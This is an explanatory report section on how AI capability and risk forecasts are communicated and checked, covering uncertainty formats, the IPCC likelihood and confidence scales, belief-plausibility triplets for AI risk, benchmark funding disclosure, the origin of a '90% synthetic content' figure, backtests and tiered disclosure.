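Frey and Osborne estimated what machines might become able to do, and they did not try to predict how many jobs employers would automate. Newspapers nevertheless often reported the 47% as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. American employment grew by more than 20 million between 2013 and 2025. This growth contradicts the forecast that newspapers reported, but does not show that either team was wrong about what machines could do.

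More recent studies look at what has happened to workers since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll data in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) and found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall.

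In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues also reported that the evidence showed no clear effect on total employment but signs of weaker demand for early-career workers. The cause is still disputed, because higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring by technology firms could explain part of the fall. If AI is responsible, its first measurable harm fell on a particular age group. Neither the 47% nor the 9% estimate could have shown this, because both sorted jobs by the work involved without considering who did it.

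## Ways to report uncertainty, and how readers take them

How forecasters publish a result affects how much of what they know reaches a regulator. Frey and Osborne calculated a probability of automation for each of 702 occupations, but most people who read about their study saw only the estimate that 47% of US jobs were at high risk.

### What each format conveys and hides

The table shows the invented forecast from the first section in seven formats. That forecast has a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to 2045.

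| Format | How the forecast might look | What it conveys | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | "2030" | A central date | How far off the date could be |
| Interval | "80% interval 2027 to 2045" | The spread, with a probability | Which dates inside it are likelier |
| Full distribution | A curve with a probability for each year | The chance of arrival before any date | How much of the curve is guesswork |
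| Fan chart | A line of rising ability inside widening bands | How uncertainty grows with time | What lies beyond the outermost band |
| Scenarios | "Fast progress: 2028. Slow progress: 2045" | How each future could come about | How likely each one is |
| Probability words | "Likely by 2040" | A rough chance, in ordinary language | The number the writer had in mind |
| Rating of the evidence | "Low confidence" | How good the evidence is | How likely or how large the event is |

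An interval can leave out a number a regulator needs, such as the average harm. Suppose a harm estimate has a 90% interval from $10 million to $1 billion a year. If the probabilities follow a log-normal distribution, the average harm is about $270 million. If every value in the range is equally likely, the average is about $500 million. A rule that cost $400 million a year and prevented all the harm would be worth its cost in the second case but not in the first. A full distribution would give the average, but forecasters often have no good reason to prefer one shape over another.

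The Bank of England has used fan charts for its inflation forecasts since 1996. The coloured bands cover only 90% of the outcomes the Bank expects. In a 2024 review for the Bank, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, recommended dropping the charts and publishing alternative scenarios. American hurricane maps use a similarly shaped cone, which contains the path of the storm's centre only about two thirds of the time. Kenneth Broad and colleagues studied Florida's 2004 hurricane season and found that many residents misread the cone, for example by assuming that they were safe outside it.

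Scenarios explain causes better than curves do, but when a scenario comes without probabilities, readers supply their own. Climate researchers designed the RCP8.5 scenario to represent very high emissions, but many later studies and news reports described it as "business as usual". Some readers similarly mistook the scenario in *AI 2027* for its authors' median forecast.

Even professionals can mean different things by the same probability words. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the work, meant a probability of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

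### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has the best-known solution to Kent's problem. Its authors use one scale for how likely something is and another for how good the evidence is. The likelihood scale gives each term a fixed range:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
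| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high, and no percentages. Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate the agreement among studies and experts as low, medium or high. Confidence is highest when the evidence is robust and agreement is high. If a statement has a likelihood term but no confidence rating, readers can assume that confidence is high or very high.

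The panel's 2021 report used both scales for climate sensitivity, the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. It gave a very likely range of 2 to 5 degrees, with high confidence in the lower limit and medium confidence in the upper one. The range alone would have suggested that the scientists were equally confident in both limits.

The second scale is most useful when a severe outcome has little evidence behind it. For very high emissions, the same report gave a likely sea-level rise of roughly 0.6 to 1 metre by 2100. It also stated, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out, because scientists poorly understand how ice sheets collapse. A planner siting a nuclear plant would take the two-metre figure into account, even though one building a cheap sea wall might ignore it.

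Authors can misuse the confidence scale by attaching it to vague statements. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, a body set up by national science academies, reviewed the panel's work and found that some authors had reported high confidence in statements with little evidence behind them. Some of these statements were too vague to refute. A forecaster could likewise assign very high confidence to "AI will have significant effects on employment" because it is so vague. Forecasters need to define the event clearly before either scale means much.

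### How readers interpret the words

David Budescu and colleagues have tested how people understand the likelihood terms. In a 2009 experiment, 223 volunteers read sentences from the panel's 2007 report and estimated the probability that each one expressed. Their estimates differed significantly from the panel's definitions, even when they could see those definitions. In a later American experiment, the team found that interpretations also varied with people's politics and views on climate change.

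The largest test, published in 2014, covered 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. In every country, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. They understood the terms better and distinguished them more clearly when each sentence included the numerical range, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

A shift towards 50% has its greatest effect on small risks. If a writer uses "very unlikely" for a 5% chance of a catastrophe and a reader takes it to mean 25%, the reader sees five times the intended risk. If the writer uses "very likely" for a 95% chance that a safeguard works and the reader hears 75%, the expected rate of failure also rises fivefold. (The percentages are illustrative.)

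Most of these participants were members of the public, and a regulator's staff may read more carefully. Still, the 2009 result suggests that a table of definitions in an appendix helps little. Writing the range beside the word takes a few characters and helped in every country tested.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Officials often worry that a range will make them look incompetent. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). They ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website and a replication with a national sample. Participants read about topics such as unemployment, immigration and global warming. Some saw a figure alone, some with a numerical range, and others with a verbal warning, for example that the true figure could be somewhat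 higher or lower.

People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. A numerical range therefore seems to reduce trust less than a vague disclaimer does, and it is also more informative.

These experiments tested statements about present facts, such as the current number of unemployed people, rather than predictions. Lauren Howe and colleagues (2019) showed a representative sample of Americans predictions of sea-level rise. Adding a best and a worst case to the central prediction increased trust in the scientists. The gain disappeared when the text also said that nobody could quantify the full effects because storm surges are unpredictable.

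That result is a problem for AI forecasters, because a forecaster who honestly reports an interval for an AI capability must also warn that the forecast model itself may be wrong. The warning may reduce the trust that the interval gained, so a developer competing for credibility has a reason to publish the interval and omit the warning.

A forecast's format also affects decisions. In an experiment by Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc (2012), participants with a limited budget decided each night whether to treat roads against ice. Those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only a predicted temperature, and they trusted the forecasts more. Unlike a forecast of 1°C, a forecast of a 30% chance of freezing doesn't look wrong when the road freezes.

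Manski made a related argument at a colloquium summarised in the National Academy of Sciences' *Communicating Uncertainty* (2018). He said that people accept the Congressional Budget Office's scores at face value under a kind of social contract, which could break down if that acceptance proves unwarranted. Experiments that measure trust minutes after someone reads a number cannot detect such a breakdown, so they may understate the long-term harm of false precision.

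Even a well-reported range may not reach the public. At the same colloquium, Laura Helmuth, then an editor at The Washington Post, said that journalists often leave out uncertainty because they already have a lot to explain. Manski gave a counterexample from August 2017. As Hurricane Harvey flooded Texas, the National Weather Service tweeted that the event was unprecedented and "all impacts are unknown". The message contained no numbers, but it was short, accurate and useful to anyone deciding whether to leave.

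### The wording of the International AI Safety Report

The climate panel's two scales would suit the *International AI Safety Report*, which has a similar purpose. *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* says that the series' procedures call for it to acknowledge where and why experts disagree. But the 2026 edition does not appear to use a defined scale. Its description of its methods covers scope, independence and review, but does not define words such as "likely" and "plausible".

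Bengio and colleagues write in their summary that progress could plausibly slow or plateau by 2030, for instance because of bottlenecks in data or energy. In a technical supplement, they write that energy bottlenecks "will likely not prevent compute scaling" before the end of the decade. Both statements can be true if "plausibly" means a 10% chance and "likely" means 85%. They can also be true if the figures are 30% and 70%, which would give a government planning its power grid a different estimate of the risk.

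The report's figure for algorithmic efficiency has a different gap. Studies suggest that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls threefold a year, and they are "unable to rule out rates ranging from 2-6x per year". This range is much better than "threefold" alone, but the report doesn't give the probability that the true rate lies within it. Assuming equal tails, the chance that progress is faster than sixfold is one in forty if the range is a 95% interval, and one in four if it is a 50% interval.

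The underlying research can be more exact. Anson Ho, one of the report's writers, and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power required halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This equals 2.8-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, which is close to the report's figures. If the report's range came from an interval like this one, policymakers were given the range without its probability.

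A clearer and only slightly longer version might be "about threefold a year (95% interval twofold to sixfold; medium confidence, because the studies rely on limited past data)".

Elsewhere, by contrast, the report seems too precise. It cites a survey in which experts predict that AI will use 7.4% of American electricity by the end of 2030 "in the median scenario", but the report gives no range. It states the figure to two significant digits even though the quantity depends on five years of investment. The survey itself may have recorded the spread of predictions.

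The report does describe the quality of its evidence in prose. Its chapter on capabilities by 2030 lists three main gaps, including a poor understanding of how benchmark scores relate to real-world performance. This list partly serves as a confidence rating, but it applies to the whole chapter, so readers have to work out which individual claims the gaps undermine.

### The UN panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly established in 2025, published a preliminary report in July. This report, too, seems to have no defined scale for confidence. It lists seven areas in which the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions, such as the effects of AI on jobs and on economy-wide productivity. The list is useful, but it amounts to a two-level scale, since everything left off it appears equally secure.

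Some statements in the main text are also firmer than the list justifies. The panel compares a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among young American workers in exposed occupations with near-zero effects in Denmark, and calls the difference evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. Later it says that current research does not allow a clear conclusion about the shape of labour-market effects. The two studies differ in their methods and in the workers they cover, so institutions might explain little of the difference. If the panel had been required to attach a confidence level to its claim about institutions, it would probably have noticed the conflict.

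The panel also reports that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete has been doubling "every four to seven months". This range may describe two separate trends rather than the uncertainty around one. A chart in the same report gives a doubling time of 6.6 months for METR's longer record and 4.6 months since October 2024. A reader who takes the range for an interval might plan for the middle, about five and a half months, without asking which trend will continue.

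A common scale for uncertainty would let governments compare the two reports. Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. There is time to adopt a scale before the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI publishes its next annual report, which will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*.

### Belief and Plausibility

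A single probability cannot show how much of it comes from evidence and how much from ignorance. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposes reporting two other numbers alongside the probability. The mathematics comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, which statisticians developed in the 1960s and 1970s.

His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. You know of one star among six sides, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Plausibility is what remains after you remove the evidence against the outcome. Two sides are blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you had to give a probability, you might answer 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

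For a catastrophe, Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one:

[C, N, I]

C is certainty that the catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it will not, and I is ignorance. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. Lohn calculates the probability from the evidence alone, as C / (C + N).

He applies this to the group of concerned experts who gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. Their answer could represent [0.25, 0.75, 0], which describes people who know everything relevant and think the outcome depends on chance, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which describes people who know almost nothing. Both give a probability of 0.25, but the Plausibility is 0.25 in the first case and 0.997 in the second. A regulator would respond to the first group by preparing for a known risk and to the second by funding research.

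#### Testing the formula

The second 0.25 depends on how the formula treats ignorance. Dividing C by C + N assumes that what the experts don't know resembles the little they do know. Another common method splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes. The table compares the methods and adds a third triplet, with the two smallest numbers swapped.

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability, C / (C + N) | Probability, ignorance split equally |
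|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 | 0.499 |
| [0.003, 0.001, 0.996] | 0.003 | 0.999 | 0.75 | 0.501 |

The experts in the last two rows hold almost the same view, since both are 99.6% ignorant, but Lohn's formula gives one of them a probability three times as high as the other's. For an expert who is totally ignorant, the formula becomes zero divided by zero and gives no answer.

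An equal split is more stable but also arbitrary. If the possible outcomes were extinction, a lesser catastrophe and neither, the same rule would give each about a third, so the answer depends on how someone divides the possible outcomes. When someone knows this little, any single probability they give mostly reflects the method used to produce it. That supports Lohn's case for reporting the triplet, but it also makes it doubtful that anyone holding the second view would have answered "25%".

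The triplets can change how a disagreement looks. Lohn shows that the concerned and skeptical groups, whose probabilities differed 250-fold, could have had the same Belief in catastrophe and differed only in their ignorance and their evidence against it. With the triplets he uses, an equal split would shrink the 250-fold gap to twofold. But he infers that the groups' Beliefs probably differed too, because they gave different reasons for their views.

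#### Combining experts

Lohn also explains how to combine the forecasts of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. The result depends first on what they mean by the remaining 85% and 80%. If they mean "I don't know", the combined Belief is 0.32, higher than either expert's own, because both give evidence for a catastrophe and neither gives any against it.

If they mean "it will not happen", their views partly conflict. The conflict is the chance that one is right that a catastrophe will happen and the other is right that it won't: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule treats it as ignorance.

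| What the experts mean by the rest | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| "It will not happen" | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| "It will not happen" | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| "It will not happen", but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| "It will not happen", but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

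The rules give nearly the same result when the experts are mostly ignorant, but different results when the experts are confident and contradict each other, as may often happen in disputes about AI risk. Suppose the concerned and skeptical groups both reported no ignorance, with triplets of [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.999, 0]. Dempster's rule then gives catastrophe a Plausibility of about 0.03%, and Yager's gives 25%.

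Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, but these groups did not, because they had spent weeks discussing the same arguments. For shared evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a kind of geometric averaging, which gives about 1.8%. An analyst could therefore report almost any figure from 0.03% to 25% by choosing the method, and would have to defend that choice just as they would a choice of average.

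Dempster's rule can also produce absurd results, as the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed. In his example, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and sees a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also sees a 1% chance of a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that neither doctor has ruled out, so combining their opinions with the rule makes it certain.

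#### What Lohn concedes

Lohn acknowledges most of these difficulties. He calls the strange and varied results of the combination rules an important shortcoming and says no rule is always the right one. When experts conflict, Belief and Plausibility may not be lower and upper limits on the probability. Experts also have to supply the triplets, which is still an attempt to "quantify the unknowable", so policymakers should be as sceptical of the triplets as of probabilities. The triplets may be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have had more practice with probabilities. He mainly aims to describe risk more clearly.

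It is not yet known whether readers would find the description clearer. Lohn counts it as an advantage that "belief" and "plausibility" are familiar words, but Budescu's participants misread "likely", which is just as familiar. A Plausibility of 99.7% means only that there is hardly any evidence against an outcome, but a minister could easily take it for near certainty. Lohn expects some "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and thinks they may motivate more aggressive policy. The terms need testing on readers before regulators rely on them, because nobody should adopt a policy after mistaking a lack of evidence for evidence of danger.

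His practical advice doesn't depend on the mathematics. He suggests that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers can be in words, much like the climate panel's confidence scale, but they separate the evidence on each side, which a single rating of "low confidence" does not.

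### One forecast, written badly and then well

A bad version of a forecast about AI programmers might read:

> Experts think AI will likely be able to do a month of a programmer's work by 2027.

Readers can't tell which experts or which work the sentence refers to, how often the AI system must succeed, what "likely" means, or whether "by 2027" includes the year itself. A better version, with invented probabilities and confidence ratings but measurements from earlier sections, might read:

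> There is about a 75% chance that by 31 December 2027 an AI system will succeed half the time at software test tasks that take a person a working month (167 hours), but only about a 15% chance that one will do so on a leading AI company's real research tasks. For the tests, the median date is June 2027, with an 80% interval from March 2027 to December 2028. The time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, is about 40 hours in September 2026. If it keeps doubling every 3.6months, it will reach 167 hours in April 2027. If it doubles every 196 days, the average pace since 2019, it will do so in October 2027. For real tasks, the median date is spring 2029. Confidence in the test forecast is medium, because the trend has lasted for years but few test tasks are this long. Confidence in the forecast for real tasks is low, because the estimate comes from two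 sets of results at one company. The intervals do not allow for a long pause in AI training. If no AI system has a time horizon above 80 hours on the tests by April 2027, the forecasters will lower the 75% to about 50%.

The second version is about ten times as long, and many people will read only its first sentence. That sentence therefore includes both the probability for the tests and the much lower probability for real work, so a journalist who quotes it alone will still report the main reason for doubt.

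## Disclosure and independent checking of forecasts

A reader of the rewritten forecast at the end of the last section knows what the forecasters expect, but can't tell whether they did the arithmetic correctly, tried other methods first, or stand to gain if people believe them.

### What an outsider can check

Forecasters who call their work transparent may have published any of eight different things.

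| What forecasters disclose | What an outsider can then check |
|---|---|
| Definition of the target | Whether the event has happened, and whether two forecasts concern the same event |
| Data | Whether the measurements contain errors, and whether leaving some out changes the result |
| Code | Whether the calculation matches its description |
| Assumptions and the reasons for them | How far the result moves under other assumptions |
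| Rejected alternatives | Whether the forecasters picked the method that gave the answer they wanted |
| Revisions, with dates | Whether they respond to evidence or quietly drop failed forecasts |
| Funding | Who paid, and whether the payer could see or influence the work |
| The forecaster's own stake | Whether one answer would bring them money, reputation or influence |

Reproducing a forecast exactly from its data and code shows little about whether it is right. The scientists who tested CovidSim reproduced the death tolls forecast in Report 9, but the actual toll rose far above the forecast for the stricter scenario.

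Forecasters rarely publish the alternatives they rejected. A developer might estimate the yearly chance of serious misuse under five equally defensible assumptions about attackers and get 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% and 8%. If it publishes only the first estimate, with all the data and code behind it, anyone can rerun the calculation and confirm the 0.5%, but nobody would know that the developer had chosen the lowest of five estimates.

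Dated revisions can also show that a forecaster reacts too slowly to new information. A careful forecaster can't predict whether her next revision will be up or down, because if she could, she would already have made it. If her probability has risen ten times in a row, she has probably been too slow, and readers can allow for that as long as she hasn't overwritten the earlier numbers.

### RAND's review of the field

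According to Sarma and colleagues, influential forecast models usually come from one team or one person, and independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, find coding errors or test other assumptions.

Sarma and colleagues' main example is Biological Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020. It estimates how much computing power developers would need to train an AI system comparable to the human brain, and when they will be able and willing to pay for it. Estimates of the brain's computing power span several orders of magnitude. Sarma and colleagues also cite an estimate that the computing power used to train leading AI models grows four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, a 1,000-fold error in the estimated requirement moves the forecast date by four to five years. If growth slowed to a doubling each year, the same error would move it by ten years. Critics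 have examined Cotra's assumptions in detail, but few researchers have built rival versions of her model, as climate scientists do with each other's models.

The RAND report calls for outside stress tests. Independent teams would rerun the leading forecast models with different inputs and build competing models with a different structure. "Red teams" would look for circumstances in which a forecast fails. Someone would also compile the assumptions of all the main models in one place, so that readers could see which ones cause the models to disagree. The institutions doing this work should be independent of the companies whose future they predict. Sarma and colleagues concede that most of this effort will come too late if advanced AI arrives very soon, but they argue that unnecessary checks would do far less harm than a lack of necessary ones.

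The finding that few people have replicated these forecasts is hard to check. The researchers did not search the literature systematically, and most of it is blog posts and forum threads, so they may have missed some attempts.

The co-authors are unusually open about having AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic write most of the drafts. They found wrong publication years, misattributed quotations and references to papers that did not exist, and each co-author then checked every reference. They saw no sign that the models' errors were biased in one direction, which matters because those companies have a stake in what people believe about AI progress.

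Readers should still check the report's facts at their sources, because some inconsistencies remain. The summary says that the wording of a survey question can move the forecast date by 10 to 15 years, while a later chapter says "decades", perhaps because that figure includes the effect of changing definitions too. One chapter reports that an AI model scored about 85% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, but a table in the next chapter describes leading AI models as well below expert level on the same test. Reports written entirely by people also contain such errors, but readers of this report know which kinds to look for.

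### An undisclosed interest

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI developed to measure AI progress. OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know this. The arrangement became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results on the benchmark.

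This account does not show that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. But outsiders could not rule it out, and such training can change a score a great deal. Suppose an AI model can solve 10% of a benchmark's problems by itself, and its developer has trained it on the answers to one problem in six. The model would then score

1/6 + 5/6 × 10% = 25%

A forecaster who extrapolated from that score would start from a figure two and a half times too high. Disclosing the funding would warn readers that the score might be inflated, but someone would have to test the model on problems the developer had never seen to find out whether it was.

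In another case the RAND report mentions, readers needed an exact description of the system behind a score, and disclosing the funding would not have helped. Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversational style and submitted it to LM Arena, a public leaderboard. The version it released to the public was substantially different. Sarma and colleagues also cite research that found outside evaluators often get substantially lower scores than developers report for the same AI models.

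People who assess forecasts have interests too. The RAND report advises governments to fund independent evaluators and names RAND as one of them. Jackson and colleagues compare the two leading methods for estimating harm from AI, and they include developers of each method. These interests don't make the work wrong, and few people outside these groups know the subject well enough to review it. Readers who know about the interests can give more weight to authors' criticism of their own side. For example, Jackson and colleagues object to using AI models as simulated experts, a practice some of them had adopted.

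### What open forecasts let critics find

METR and the AI Futures Project have both published enough for outsiders to check and criticize their work. METR publishes its corrections, including the March 2026 change to its curves, and the results of alternative methods it tried. Fithian could therefore recompute METR's time horizons with a different measure of difficulty. The AI Futures Project released the simulation behind *AI 2027*, which allowed titotal to discover that a published graph did not match the simulation. The group corrected several errors and later explained why its new forecast model gave different dates.

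Critics could use the released code to see how much the assumption of superexponential growth affected the forecast. They still had to judge for themselves whether the assumption was reasonable, so the code did not settle the dispute over it.

Openness can also make careful forecasters look worse than secretive ones. Anyone can list METR's mistakes because METR has published them, but a developer's promise of a capability "in the near future" is too vague to be proved wrong. If regulators count published corrections against a forecaster, forecasters will publish fewer of them.

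### Where the 90% figure came from

Some forecasts have no calculation to check. O'Reilly's *The Impact of Synthetic Content* is one of many publications to repeat the prediction that up to 90% of online content could be synthetic by 2026, which it attributes to Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol's report on deepfakes, *Facing reality?* (2022), contains the figure but credits it to unnamed "experts". A reader could easily take these to be the 80 or more law enforcement experts who attended Europol's workshops, but the footnote cites only *Deepfakes*, a 2020 book by Nina Schick.

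Reason's *That Time We Tried To Make Sense of a Statistic* quotes the passage in the book. The estimate came from one man, Victor Riparbelli, whose company Synthesia sells AI-generated video. He believed that synthetic video might account for up to 90% of all video in as little as three to five years. In her own article, *We need to talk about data*, Schick attributed a similar estimate to "some experts", changed the period to five to seven years, and allowed that it might be ambitious. UTS (2026), an Australian university, mentioned the prediction in a September 2026 newsletter but gave the figure as 92%.

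| Where the figure appears | Whose estimate | Share | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schick's book, as Reason quotes it | The head of a synthetic-video company | Up to 90% of video | In three to five years |
| Article by Schick | "Some experts" | 90% of online video | In five to seven years |
| Europol | "Experts" | As much as 90% of online content | 2026 |
| O'Reilly | Europol | Up to 90% of online content | 2026 |
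| UTS | Europol | 92% of material on the internet | No date |

One businessman's guess about his own market, reported in the book, appears in the police report as an expert estimate about the whole internet. Europol does not explain the change from video to all content, or the date, although 2026 is in the middle of Schick's longer period if she was counting from 2020. Schick may not have been neutral either, because SAG-AFTRA's *Nina Schick*, a profile by the American actors' union, lists her as an adviser to Synthesia. The profile gives no start date, so she may have taken the role after the book was published.

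Riparbelli (2025), in *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon*, recalls predicting that 95% of internet content would be AI-generated by 2025, though his original prediction was different. He adds that the present share is hard to measure.

Although 2026 has arrived, nobody can properly score Europol's claim. Europol counts any media that AI has generated or manipulated, which might include a holiday photograph that a phone has sharpened. Europol also doesn't say whether to count files, hours or views, and the choice can change the result. For example, UTS reports a study by the marketing company Graphite in which about half of a sample of English-language articles were mostly AI-generated, but only 14% of the articles that ranked in Google searches were. The study relied on AI-detection software and did not cover video.

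An official who followed the footnote would have learned that the estimate did not come from Europol's own research. Europol could have prevented the confusion by writing "the head of a synthetic-video company" instead of "experts".

### Checking a forecast before the event

Insurers can check their flood risk models against flood records, but Jackson and colleagues point out that modellers of AI catastrophes have no such records, and that waiting for some would defeat the purpose of the models. Four kinds of partial check are available in the meantime.

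#### Backtests

In a backtest, an analyst sets the recent data aside, works out what the forecast model would have predicted at an earlier date, and compares the prediction with what happened.

In March 2025, for example, METR reported that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the leading AI models, had a horizon of about one hour. Extending that trend by a year gives 2^(12/7), or about 3.3 hours, but METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. The trend would have reached 12 hours in March 2027, about a year too late.

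In a backtest, the analyst must use only information that was available at the forecast date. A doubling time of 131 days would have given a forecast of about seven hours, which is closer to the actual result, but METR calculated that doubling time partly from the results that the backtest is meant to predict. Analysts can also fool themselves by testing many models. If 20 worthless models each have an independent 5% chance of passing a backtest by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

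Old forecasts of human-level AI provide another kind of backtest, since some of their dates have passed. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 such predictions, which could not distinguish expert predictions from non-expert ones or from past predictions that had failed. Most of those forecasters made informal guesses, so their record is little evidence of how accurate today's methods are.

#### Sensitivity and stable rankings

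An error in an input is less worrying if a sensitivity analysis shows that the harm estimate hardly changes when that input does. Jackson and colleagues also suggest testing whether the inputs rank the same in importance when different experts supply the numbers.

They propose measuring importance with Shapley values, a method from game theory. The modeller changes the inputs one after another, records how much each adds to the result, and averages over every possible order. For example, an expert might think AI will quadruple the number of attacks and double their success rate, which raises the harm from 1 unit to 8. Changing the number of attacks adds 3 units if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its average contribution is 4.5 units. Changing the success rate adds 1 or 4, for an average of 2.5. The two averages add up to the full increase of 7 units.

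Suppose one expert expects four times as many attacks and twice the success rate, while a second expects twice as many attacks and four times the success rate. They forecast the same number of successful attacks but disagree about which factor matters more. A regulator should not then rely on this model to decide whether to deter attackers or strengthen defences. A stable ranking would be more useful, but it would show only that the model is consistent, because even a model that leaves out defenders could rank attackers' skills in the same order every time.

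#### Testing the parts

Researchers can test some of a harm model's inputs by experiment even when they can't test the whole model. Developers and evaluators already run uplift studies, for instance by giving novice hackers an AI system and a task. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing the results of these studies with the model's estimate before adding the results to the model. If the modeller adds the results first, the estimate will automatically agree with them.

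The trial with novices in a biology laboratory shows how much such a test can rule out. Its 95% interval for uplift on a typical task ran from 0.74 to 2.62. A harm model that assumed a fivefold uplift from the same AI systems would fail the test. Models that assumed uplifts of 1.2 and 2.5 would both pass, although the second is about twice the first.

Accurate parts can also form an inaccurate whole, as with the two emergency pumps that a single flood could disable.

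#### Several models

If forecast models built on different assumptions agree, that is some evidence that the result does not depend on those assumptions. Disagreement shows which assumptions matter most. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend keeping several models of the same risk, and suggest averaging their results as weather forecasters do. But weather forecasters can give more weight to the models that have been most accurate. Nobody has a record of how accurate models of AI catastrophes have been, so the weights would be another judgement.

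Agreement also means less when the models share data or when their authors share beliefs. If n models are equally accurate and any two of them have errors with a correlation of ρ (rho), averaging them is worth as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. With a correlation of one half, ten models are worth 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand are worth slightly less than two.

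The RAND report treats the shift towards earlier dates as stronger evidence because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models, which the report considers independent methods. But it also warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. Nobody has measured how correlated these errors are, but the correlation is probably well above zero because survey respondents and market traders read many of the same papers and blogs.

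#### What the checks leave open

These checks can expose mistakes, but a forecast could pass them all and still be wrong. They can't establish that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% rather than 10%, because either figure is consistent with no catastrophe so far. They also miss any route to disaster that no modeller has thought of.

Modellers can at least notice when a forecast stops being valid. Jackson and colleagues propose a register that lists every assumption, the evidence for it and the modeller's confidence in it. A new attack campaign or a much more capable AI model would prompt a review of the assumptions it affects. Most participants in their workshop preferred such triggers to a fixed calendar alone, because a yearly review might come months after an important assumption had failed.

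### What developers can reasonably withhold

Full disclosure would sometimes do harm. An attacker could use a detailed model of a biological attack as a guide, because it lists the steps, shows which of them stop most attackers, and estimates how much AI would help with each.

Companies also have commercial secrets. Developers hold the best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research, such as records of who wrote which code and how many experiments AI agents ran. Competitors could use this evidence to learn how a company organises its research. But this secrecy prevents others from checking important claims. For example, Anthropic redacted the main evidence behind METR's finding that AI had accelerated Anthropic's work. Sarma and colleagues suggest that developers record such data in a standard format now, so that they could later give regulators totals without the underlying records.

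Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, in which different recipients get different levels of detail. For an estimate of biological misuse, the tiers might look like this:

| Recipient | What it would receive |
|---|---|
| The public | The target, the result with its range, the general structure of the model, the main assumptions, the funding, and a description of what the developer has withheld |
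| Independent auditors | The code, the value of each input, the test results and the rejected alternatives |
| Government security agencies | The dangerous technical steps and any weaknesses in safeguards that the developer has not yet fixed |

Some participants in the workshop thought that a model's structure is often more useful to outsiders than its input values, which are more sensitive and apply to fewer situations. Readers can find some serious faults from the structure. For example, a reader who saw that a simulation treated errors in the steps of an attack as independent could ask for a second run with the errors linked. But readers also need the values to find mistakes like the one in the ransomware study, where an expert apparently overlooked the starting figure.

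Restricting details to approved experts also excludes critics whom nobody would have thought to approve, such as titotal. For most capability timelines, this is a good reason to publish everything except genuine trade secrets, since a doubling time is of little use to an attacker. The case for restricting access is much stronger for harm estimates, but only for some of the details.

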